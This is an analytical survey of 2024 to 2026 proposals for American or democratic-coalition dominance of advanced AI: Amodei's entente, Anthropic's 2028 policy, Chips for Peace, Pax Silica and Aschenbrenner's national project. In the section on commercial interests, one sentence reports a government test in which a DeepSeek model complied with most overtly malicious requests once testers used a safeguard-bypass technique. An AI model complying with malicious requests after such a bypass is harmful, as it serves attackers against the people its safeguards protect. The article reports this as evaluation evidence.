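# Proposals for the United States or a coalition of democracies to dominate advanced AI

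## What it means for a state to dominate advanced AI

Since 2024, several writers, companies and officials have argued that the United States, alone or with other democracies, should gain a commanding lead in artificial intelligence and use it to set terms for the rest of the world. Two versions are especially well known. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would take the lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that support it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of OpenAI, expects a government-led crash programme, which he calls "the Project" and compares to the building of the atomic bomb.

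Both rest on the claim that whoever leads in the most capable AI can set the terms for everyone else, so the leader should be a democracy. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must be able to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". *2028* (2026), a policy paper from his company, Anthropic, says that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. A US government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, makes a similar claim in commercial terms, saying that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will "set the global standards".

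"Setting the terms" can mean that everyone buys a country's chips and software, or that nobody can resist its army. These are very different, and much of the disagreement over these proposals comes from people switching between the two meanings.

### The vocabulary

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at most cognitive work. Writers call it AGI (artificial general intelligence), powerful AI or superintelligence, and they differ on how capable it must be. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes it most fully, as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Because there are so many copies, a state with one such system has in effect acquired a very large and very able workforce. Aschenbrenner sets a higher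 threshold for "superintelligence", which he uses to mean systems much smarter than any human.

Recent official American usage has made the term "superintelligence" less clear. In the autumn of 2026 President Trump began to call all AI "super intelligence", and according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) he has since said he is banning the older term. The government's own site now lists school lessons under "super intelligence", so officials who use the phrase in a federal document do not necessarily expect machines to surpass people.

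Compute is the computing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Export controls are legal limits on selling the best of those chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The controls do not cover remote use of the chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese firms Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on controlled American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

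Model weights are the numbers that hold everything a model has learned in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, which is why Aschenbrenner, in the chapter "IV. The Project" of *Situational Awareness*, treats the theft of weights as the loss of the whole effort.

In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up AI research so much that each generation of models built the next one faster. In January 2026, Amodei thought models might be only one or two years from building their successors without human help. He warns that this could create a "runaway advantage", in which the leader's models widen the gap by themselves. The case for dominance relies heavily on this idea, because an intelligence explosion would let a small head start grow into a large one.

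### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, an essay opposing the strategy, the physicist Max Tegmark writes that other people privately use "hegemony" or "crush China" for what Amodei calls an entente. These labels describe different outcomes, and an argument for one does not necessarily support another.

A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. American companies currently have a lead. Anthropic estimates that their models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it concedes that such estimates are uncertain. China is much further behind in chips than in models. An analysis cited by Anthropic forecasts that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic is an interested party in presenting these figures, because it competes with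 the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls.

Decisive superiority is an advantage large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals together. Aschenbrenner illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness*. A US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. The war shows what a technological lead can do, but it falls short of decisive superiority because Iraq was a single opponent without nuclear weapons. The same coalition could not have dictated terms to the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would defeat nuclear arsenals too, a much larger claim than the Gulf War can support.

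Hegemony is the position of a state that sets and enforces the main rules for others while they remain formally independent. The nuclear nonproliferation regime is a partial example. Most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear power in return, under rules that *Situational Awareness* describes as resting ultimately on American military power. The example is only partial because the Soviet Union, which Washington could not coerce, helped write the treaty. A state can evidently set many rules without being able to defeat every other state. A benevolent hegemon would use its position for the good of those it dominates as well as its own.

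A singleton is a stronger condition still. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine, and it could even arise because everyone comes to share the same values. Bostrom sees advantages in a singleton, chiefly an end to arms races. The drawback is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", because nothing outside it can correct it. When an ordinary state ruins itself, its neighbours can overtake it and its people can leave.

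Each of these conditions requires something more than the one before it. A lead becomes superiority only if the leader turns better models into weapons or wealth faster than its rivals can respond. Superiority becomes hegemony only if the leader chooses to use it to make rules for others. Bostrom describes how the last step could happen. An agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to keep everyone else from catching up. A state with such a lead could choose not to do this.

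Some proposals describe more than one kind of dominance, and Amodei's describes three within two paragraphs. He first asks for a lead, which may be "even just a temporary one", and then for "robust military superiority", which is close to decisive superiority. He ends by hoping for permanent hegemony, an "eternal 1991" that would extend the years when liberal democracy seemed to have won.

### Sorting the proposals

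It helps to ask of each proposal who would hold the advantage, how large it must be, and what it is for.

| Proposal | Who holds the advantage | How large | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entente of Amodei | A coalition of democracies working closely with private companies | Anything from a temporary edge to robust military superiority | Defence, and bargaining with a share of the benefits |
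| The 2028 policy of Anthropic | American companies, behind export controls | 12 to 24 months | Shaping norms, deterring aggression, leverage over Beijing |
| The Project in *Situational Awareness* | The US government with merged laboratories, at the head of a democratic coalition | A "clear lead", ideally years and not months | Winning the race, then enforcing non-proliferation worldwide |
| The programme on *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* | American companies that export to allies and partners | The largest "ecosystem", with no figure given | Global standards, economic and security rewards |

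The answers to the first question overlap. An advantage held by "American companies" already depends on allies, since Anthropic credits the lead in chips to firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. A purely national strategy would have to keep those countries' cooperation or do without it.

How much AI capability a country needs relative to its rivals depends largely on its purpose. Defence requires the least, since the country only needs enough capability that no rival can overpower it, and near-parity might be sufficient. Bargaining requires a lead over the countries it is meant to persuade, because they won't give up much for a system they could build themselves within a year. Enforcing rules on unwilling great powers requires close to decisive superiority. Several proposals start with defence, the easiest purpose to justify, and then move on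 to the others. For example, Amodei wants a democratic coalition to be able to contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, which means having some control over what other governments do at home.

A lead can also be useful for reasons unrelated to foreign powers. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be far enough ahead that it could, for example, halt for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe. A two-year lead would make this possible, but he expects that nobody would dare to do it with a lead of two months.

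### The argument in five premises

Put together from its various statements, the case for dominance runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI is coming soon.
2. A lead in it can become decisive.
3. Rivals cannot or will not stop the leader.
4. The leader will use its position well.
5. Power inside the leading state stays accountable.

If all five hold, a democracy or a group of democracies should seek the lead and use it to set the terms.

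"Soon" matters in the first premise because the current American advantage is in chips and is unlikely to last. Amodei estimates that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. He also acknowledges that advanced AI could be considerably further off, in which case the advantage might disappear before it mattered. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027. In an early challenge, *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) argued that the assumptions behind this timetable needed more scrutiny than they had received.

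On the second premise, that a short lead could be decisive, Aschenbrenner suggests in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might be enough if AI research accelerates sharply. Both the hope for an American lead and the fear of a Chinese one depend on this premise. If a lead of a year or two is not decisive, an American lead cannot deliver what its advocates promise, but a Chinese lead would not be a conquest either, and much of the urgency would disappear. Some would remain, since autocracies could, Amodei argues, use AI to make themselves almost impossible to overthrow even if no country could dominate the rest.

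The third premise is hard to reconcile with how its supporters describe China, which has to be strong enough to justify a race but too weak to prevent the other side from winning it. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this difficulty: he thinks that China could build more electric power than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks, so for him the premise holds only if American laboratories first become secure. The premise also assumes that the rival will not stop the leader by means other than catching up. A government that believed the second premise would have strong reasons to sabotage the leader, threaten it or seek a treaty.

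The fourth premise is about how the leading state treats foreigners, and the fifth is about whether a president, an agency or a company could turn the same tools on the state's own citizens and institutions, so a country might satisfy only one of them. The two leading advocates disagree about accountability. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner relies on constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. He says that these have held for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested. Amodei worries that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could get around those safeguards, and he considers AI companies, including his own, a further danger.

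The argument depends on all five premises being true. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole set about 33 per cent. That may still be enough to act on if the alternative is bad enough, and advocates mostly think the alternative is a world in which Beijing sets the terms. More modest versions of the argument require less. For example, a coalition that wants only to avoid conquest doesn't need a decisive lead, though it must still worry about how its members' governments use the technology at home.

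### Who builds frontier models now

The most capable AI models come from private American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. No government is publicly known to train a frontier model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of what a state-run effort would require, therefore treats US government control as a scenario and describes actual development as mainly private, with minimal oversight. The closest Chinese competitors, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are also companies, though Anthropic stresses that they operate under the Communist Party's jurisdiction and that the Chinese military already buys commercial models.

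The US government has begun working more closely with the AI industry without taking over development. The Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the national laboratories to apply AI to science. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that on 4 October 2026 the president chose his director of national intelligence to lead a new body that includes the vice president and the treasury secretary. In November, the Justice Department announced a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the announcement, as quoted by Engadget, that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators".

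State ownership is the least settled part of what dominance means. The US government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that Trump had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as other companies it might take stakes in. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), news emerged in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering the government 5 per cent of his company. In late November Trump said he had thought about a stake in Nvidia. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reported on 1 December that his advisers wanted the idea taken seriously, that the treasury secretary opposed it, and that Trump had not yet raised it with the company.

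## The entente: a lead for a coalition of democracies

Amodei described his entente in two paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, calling it his "current guess" at the best strategy. He took the name from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research institute.

Amodei expects AI to improve health and relieve poverty across most of the world, but he sees no strong reason why it should favour peace or democracy. He thinks it will probably be very good at propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats already rely on. He therefore concludes that democracies will have to fight to make AI favour democracy, and that they need the upper hand when the technology arrives to do this.

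### The bargain, step by step

The coalition would first secure its own supply of chips and build AI as fast as it can, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. American export controls already restrict some of this access. The coalition would then turn part of its lead into military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI for any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, a program President Eisenhower announced in 1953, through which the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses abroad while trying to limit the dangers.

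As more countries accept the bargain, the adversaries that hold out become isolated. Amodei hopes they will eventually be better off accepting it too. They would stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits, and avoid a fight with a stronger opponent.

Whether this works depends on what a country can get elsewhere. If a government wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices and only the coalition can supply it, the coalition can attach demanding political conditions. If a Chinese company will sell a slightly weaker model cheaply and without conditions, the coalition has to ask for less or lose the customer. Denying chips to China is therefore a defensive measure that also strengthens the coalition's bargaining position with prospective members, because it makes it harder for Chinese companies to offer a good alternative.

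The adversaries themselves would be the hardest to persuade to accept the offer. In the same essay, Amodei hopes that democracies will use their superior AI to provide information channels that autocracies cannot block. He imagines every citizen carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A ruling party considering the bargain would have to see its own fall as a likely result. Its population might gain enormously from better medicine and faster growth, but the party makes the decision, and it might forgo those gains to stay in power.

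Using AI's benefits as leverage is also in tension with Amodei's view, elsewhere in the essay, that it is a moral imperative for the developing world not to miss out. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. If the coalition withheld a malaria vaccine from a country for refusing to join, it would go against that imperative, but if it supplied the vaccine anyway, it would give up some of its leverage. The coalition could perhaps give medicines to everyone and reserve chips and the strongest models for members, but Amodei does not say where he would draw the line.

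### Why the lead might be temporary and the result "eternal"

With "eternal 1991", Amodei alludes to the collapse of the Soviet Union and to Francis Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy had triumphed for good. He notes that democracy has since retreated in places, that trade did not liberalise China as American policymakers had expected, and that the internet may have helped autocrats. An advantage in AI would have to make democracy's gains last, which the advantage of 1991 did not do.

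He nevertheless accepts that the coalition's technical advantage may be temporary, and says that democracies "may be able to parlay" it into a durable one. He does not explain in detail how they would do this, but the most natural reading is that the lead only has to last until enough countries have joined. A rival that caught up later would have a comparable model but would face a much larger bloc with most of the world's trade and research.

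A footnote suggests a further reason for Amodei's caution. In 2024 he thought that AI would probably help build better AI, but less than many people imagine, because things other than intelligence also limit progress. On that view, whoever leads in AI cannot count on the lead growing, so any lasting advantage has to come from politics. By January 2026 he was instead warning of a "runaway advantage". A country with such an advantage would need anyone else's agreement much less.

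### How the position changed in 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* gave more attention to threats and to containing autocracies than to the bargain. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work, and the aims are similar. The 2024 essay already discussed preventing human rights abuses in authoritarian countries. The main difference is that the emphasis shifted from persuading outsiders to join to holding them back.

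In May 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, turned the strategy into a policy programme. It expects transformative AI by 2028, and its paper describes two ways that year could look. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a much more capable model, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI underpins the global economy, and Chinese companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. In the second, Chinese models are a few months behind, but Beijing has brought them into its economy and armed forces faster, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the developing world.

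Anthropic divides the competition into four "fronts": how capable a country's models are, how well its own economy and government adopt them, how widely it distributes them abroad, and whether it stays politically stable through the economic disruption. It ranks capability first, but concedes in its second scenario that a rival could make up for weaker models through faster adoption and cheaper exports, which implies that a lead of a few months in model quality is not decisive.

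To reach the first scenario, the company makes three requests of policymakers:

- Close the gaps in export controls, including smuggling, the remote use of chips in foreign data centres, and sales of chipmaking equipment. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.
- Act against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs, and it wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal.
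- Promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers cannot establish themselves abroad first.

In the paper, Anthropic also expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. If so, the United States would have to renew its lead every year and keep its export controls effective for as long as the contest lasts. This is in tension with the paper's argument for "locking in" a lead during a brief window. The claim that a lead compounds reconciles the two: more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms and better models, and those models help to build their successors. The window matters much more if this effect is strong.

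Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety, and says they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead, because that gives Washington something to bargain with. But a government that is far behind may suspect that any agreed limits are meant to keep it behind. The argument also leaves open how large the lead should be before talks begin.

Talks between the United States and China have proved possible without an American lead of one or two years. In November 2026, with the two countries' leaders about to meet in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they would work out ways to warn each other about safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Six months earlier, Anthropic had estimated the American lead at "at least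 several months". By November the talks had produced little, and an emergency channel that the two sides had discussed in September was not yet working.

### The coalition of June 2026

Amodei returned to the subject a month after *2028* in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his fullest account of what members of the coalition would owe each other. He begins by rejecting the treatment of AI as a branch of trade policy, in which the aim is to spread one's own technology around the world. Amodei thinks that AI will be the main source of military and economic power, and that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. His objection to the trade approach is in tension with his company's request, a month earlier, for more exports of American AI, though the two are compatible if the exports go mainly to countries that accept the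 coalition's terms.

Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, so that a company could satisfy several governments at once, and cooperate against terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI. They would defend each other with AI-driven drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. Amodei also wants them to harmonise the approval of AI-designed drugs and to coordinate their economic policies, because a collapse in employment in one country could spread to others.

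In return, members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. In 2024, the condition was that countries support a strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei now wants to begin with democracies and then admit states that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the coalition's standards. A monarchy could apparently join if it gave up automated surveillance of its critics. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs.

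That last assurance makes the offer easier for an autocrat to accept than the 2024 version, but it conflicts with the ban on repression, since repression is the most sensitive internal matter for many governments. The essay does not say who would judge whether a member had broken the ban, or whether the coalition would expel an important supplier for breaking it.

### Altman's coalition and Chips for Peace

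Sam Altman made a shorter case for a coalition in a Washington Post article in July 2024, three months before Amodei. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that he described a choice between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power, and insisted there was "no third option". He recommended better security for AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions.

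Most of Altman's plan concerned what the US government should do. The longer extracts in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) show that, under the plan, other countries would accept American rules about which chips, training data and code their data centres may hold. Altman suggested two very different models for the institutions: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. He did not set out terms for joining.

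Altman came closer to doing so in a Financial Times article of July 2026, which proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as described in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He noted that the atomic energy agency had operated while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. The proposal replaced the democratic test of 2024 with a test of conduct, as Amodei's June essay had.

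*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the most carefully specified version. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who worked at OpenAI for four and a half years before moving to the Institute for Law & AI, proposed three linked commitments. Members would regulate their most capable AI systems to prevent catastrophes. The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, particularly with poorer members. All members would stop outsiders from undermining the other two, chiefly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing.

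The scheme depends on a few allied countries controlling the supply of chips. By O'Keefe's count, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to make them. An expelled member would lose access to the best chips and software. Inspectors from a central body, other members and national intelligence services would all look for violations.

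Benefit-sharing has a clearer purpose here than in Amodei's essay, because it compensates countries for what they give up under the other two commitments. Countries could receive subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash, and O'Keefe wants them to decide what they need. He also sees a danger that a country given chips and model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Access to a model running on someone else's computers is safer for the donor but leaves the recipient dependent.

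O'Keefe's proposal also places obligations on the leading countries, whereas in Amodei's 2024 version they mainly make promises. The United States would have to regulate its own companies to a common standard, and O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members. He acknowledges that this works best while private companies build most frontier AI, because governments are less likely to police their own programmes or national champions strictly.

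O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should belong. He puts them at the core because they control the chips. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and if it succeeds, the threat of cutting a country off from chips would lose much of its force. The agreement would then be seriously weakened unless China joined.

### Pax Silica and the export programme

Pax Silica is the closest thing to an existing coalition. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to protect the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI depends on. Seven countries signed its founding declaration, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Taiwan, the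 most important chipmaker, takes part without having signed.

Members promise rather little. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), they committed to "pro-innovation" regulation and agreed to widen access to computing power and explore joint exports of AI technology. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the commitment as favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This is close to the opposite of Chips for Peace, where a country gains access by agreeing to regulate.

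On 15 November 2026, a smaller group went further when the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. It treats protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure as a shared task and proposes five working groups, including one on AI security. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) describes the signatories as joined by a "shared interest in the sovereignty, security, and prosperity of our peoples". VOA reported that they also agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The declaration shares the entente's aim of denying technology to adversaries but does not include its provisions on democracy.

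Two of the ten signatories, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are monarchies without competitive national elections. Hudson Institute (2026) noted in January that they were the eighth and ninth countries to join Pax Silica. Canada and Mexico had still not joined after the June summit. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists their absence among criticisms of the initiative, though it defends the initiative overall. American officials sometimes use democratic language. When India signed in February, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg spoke of open, democratic innovation, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). But he told a congressional committee that the defining question was who would control the "industrial foundations" of AI and who would have to depend on them, as quoted by New India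 Abroad. A Gulf state with capital and cheap energy can contribute to those foundations whatever its form of government.

Pax Silica's critics and founders disagree about whether it is meant to exclude other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some Indian commentators saw a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department said at the launch that it did not intend to isolate any country. Asked about the November declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed groupings and to dividing countries along ideological lines. The objection about ideology applies more to Amodei's coalition of democracies than to Pax Silica, which includes Qatar.

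The Trump administration's programme for exporting American AI requires even less of buyers, whose main obligation is to pay. The Biden administration had attached more conditions. Its "diffusion rule" sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. When the Trump administration set out to replace the rule, Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping tiers and using chips to strike deals with countries that might otherwise lean towards China. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, favoured data-centre partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to protect the American lead in computing power. Both treated the Gulf states as bargaining partners on the basis of strategy rather than shared values.

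Buyers and partners also have reason to ask how secure their access is. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had to withdraw both for a time, SiliconANGLE reported. Helberg called the government's approach to releasing advanced models careful and deliberate, and said it was partly meant to protect friends and partners from attack, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). That may well have been the motive, but one government could still cut off what the coalition offers its members. O'Keefe wanted procedures to restrain this kind of unilateral action.

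### Which of these are coalitions of democracies

| Proposal | Who can join | What members give | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 entente of Amodei | Democracies, then countries that support their strategy | Support for promoting democracy | A share of the benefits of powerful AI |
| The June 2026 coalition of Amodei | Democracies, then states that meet its standards | Export controls, common safety rules, no AI-powered repression | Chips, shared benefits, mutual defence |
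| Altman's 2024 coalition | The United States and allied nations | Acceptance of rules on chips, data and code | Access to the technology and its benefits |
| Chips for Peace, by O'Keefe | Most states that accept the terms, possibly China | Safety regulation, inspections, export controls | Models, chips, technical help or cash |
| Pax Silica | Friendly states useful to the supply chain | Non-binding cooperation, light regulation | Investment, trade, wider access to computing power |
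| The American export programme | Approved buyers | Payment | American chips, models and software |

Only Amodei's two versions of the entente and Altman's 2024 article describe coalitions of democracies, and Amodei's would admit other states later. Chips for Peace has democracies at its core for practical reasons, but membership would depend on a state's conduct. Pax Silica and the export programme are coalitions of suppliers and customers.

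Amodei's case for military superiority relies on the holders being democracies, answerable to voters and less likely to use AI for repression. It does not extend to Pax Silica, in which the Emirates help to guard the technology. Pax Silica needs a different defence, for instance that a secure supply of chips benefits all its members or that the Gulf states would otherwise buy from China.

Amodei's coalition would face a similar choice. To deny chips to adversaries, it needs the cooperation of every country through which chips might pass, including some undemocratic ones. Admitting undemocratic countries on easy terms would give the coalition control over the supply chain but make it less democratic, while insisting on its standards may lead some of them to resell chips or turn to Chinese suppliers. Amodei proposes making membership so valuable that they meet the standards anyway, which is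 plausible only while the coalition is well ahead.

### The commercial interest of the advocates

All of Anthropic's policy requests would also benefit the company. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, a law against distillation would protect its models from copying, and export promotion would bring it customers. Chipmakers lose sales under export controls, but Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them. Its business would also do very well in its favoured scenario for 2028, in which a few laboratories lead, all of them American.

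Altman's 2024 article attracted similar suspicion. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* said it implied that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. The Center for AI Policy's *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024), a polemic from an advocacy group, claimed that his governance agenda that July was mostly a request for public money and contained no concrete safety proposals. The claim about safety is somewhat unfair, since protecting model weights from theft is also a safety measure. But a company that needs data centres and power plants does gain when the government helps provide them.

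Those who disagree with Anthropic also have commercial interests, so such interests do not show which side is right. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Meta sells to a mass market, so that position suits its business about as well as Anthropic's position suits Anthropic.

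Anthropic's main reply is that a close race would make everyone less careful. Companies would release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese safeguards are weaker, but they don't show that American companies would slow down if China fell further behind. In Anthropic's own scenario, several American laboratories would still be competing with each other at the frontier.

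Amodei's other reply is that companies need restraints too. In the June essay he worries that it isn't safe to fully entrust AI to either governments or companies, compares powerful companies to the East India Company, and asks for more separation of power inside AI firms than is normal in business. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed to hold the company to its mission. In July he also called for mandatory safety testing. A company interested only in growth would be less likely to ask for this, though a large firm can bear the cost of testing more easily than a small one.

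Anthropic's case for export controls is stronger because some groups with no models to sell agree with it. The Carnegie Endowment and CNAS both wanted tougher enforcement in 2025. The lead of 12 to 24 months has less support. It is Anthropic's own estimate of what its recommended policies could achieve, and the company claims only that such a lead "may be possible".

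## The national project: a government-led crash programme

A national project would put the US government in charge of building AI, which Amodei's coalition would leave to private companies. Its advocates agree with Amodei that the United States must lead, but they doubt that competing companies can protect that lead from foreign spies, or that company executives should decide how to use it.

### What separates a project from ordinary support

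People who call for "a Manhattan Project for AI" can mean anything from a larger research budget to the nationalisation of OpenAI. Four features distinguish a national project from the other ways in which a government can support an industry:

- State direction: officials decide which systems to build and in what order.
- Priority claims: the project gets chips, electricity and equipment before other customers do.
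- Secrecy: staff need security clearances, and results stay inside the project unless the government releases them.
- A single goal: the programme exists to build advanced AI before a rival does, and other uses of the technology wait.

A subsidy need not have any of these features, because the company that receives the money can still decide what to build. A government that buys AI for its own offices is a customer, and the supplier can still sell the same model to everyone else. Regulation limits what a company may do without giving it a task. Governments often combine such measures with one or two features of a national project. Defence contracts, for instance, are often secret, but secrecy alone does not make a contract a national project.

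State direction matters most, since without it the government is only helping companies carry out their own plans. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) use a slightly different definition, in which the government starts the project, private computing power is brought together in one place, and spending on compute reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. They do not specify how secret the project would be or how much it would rely on companies.

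### Aschenbrenner's forecast and design

Aschenbrenner's chapter on the Project in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is mainly a forecast. He expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whichever party holds the White House, and he argues separately that this would be better than the alternatives.

*Situational Awareness* forecasts that AI revenues and abilities will grow each year until most leading scientists, executives and officials accept that AGI is close. It also predicts a frightening demonstration along the way, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that breaks into critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories might cause similar alarm. In this scenario, officials start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they need a Manhattan Project for AI. Between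 late 2026 and 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location, and the government has a trillion-dollar computing cluster built at record speed.

Aschenbrenner cites the Covid pandemic as evidence that a slow government can move suddenly. In February 2020 few American officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The comparison supports his claim that the government can spend heavily at short notice. It gives less support to the claim that the government would take over an industry, because most of the pandemic money went to households, businesses and local governments, and private companies still made the vaccines.

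Aschenbrenner wants the state involved mainly to protect against espionage. A company on its own probably cannot resist an intelligence service that has made stealing its model weights a top priority. Adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, limits on leaving the job, and work inside a SCIF, a room built for handling classified material. The data centres would need physical protection that only a government can provide. He thinks security alone would make a government project necessary.

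He also favours a merged project on safety grounds. Each company fears that its competitors will carry on if it stops to check its systems, while a merged project could give up some of its lead to be more careful. He thinks regulation would be too slow, since the situation could change every week during an intelligence explosion. And he argues that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He isn't confident that officials would handle this well, but thinks leaving it to start-ups looks worse.

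Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government, so the laboratories would not necessarily become government property. He predicts that the companies will "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) agree to merge. Congress would provide the money, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the plan the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history, a stronger description than Aschenbrenner's own.

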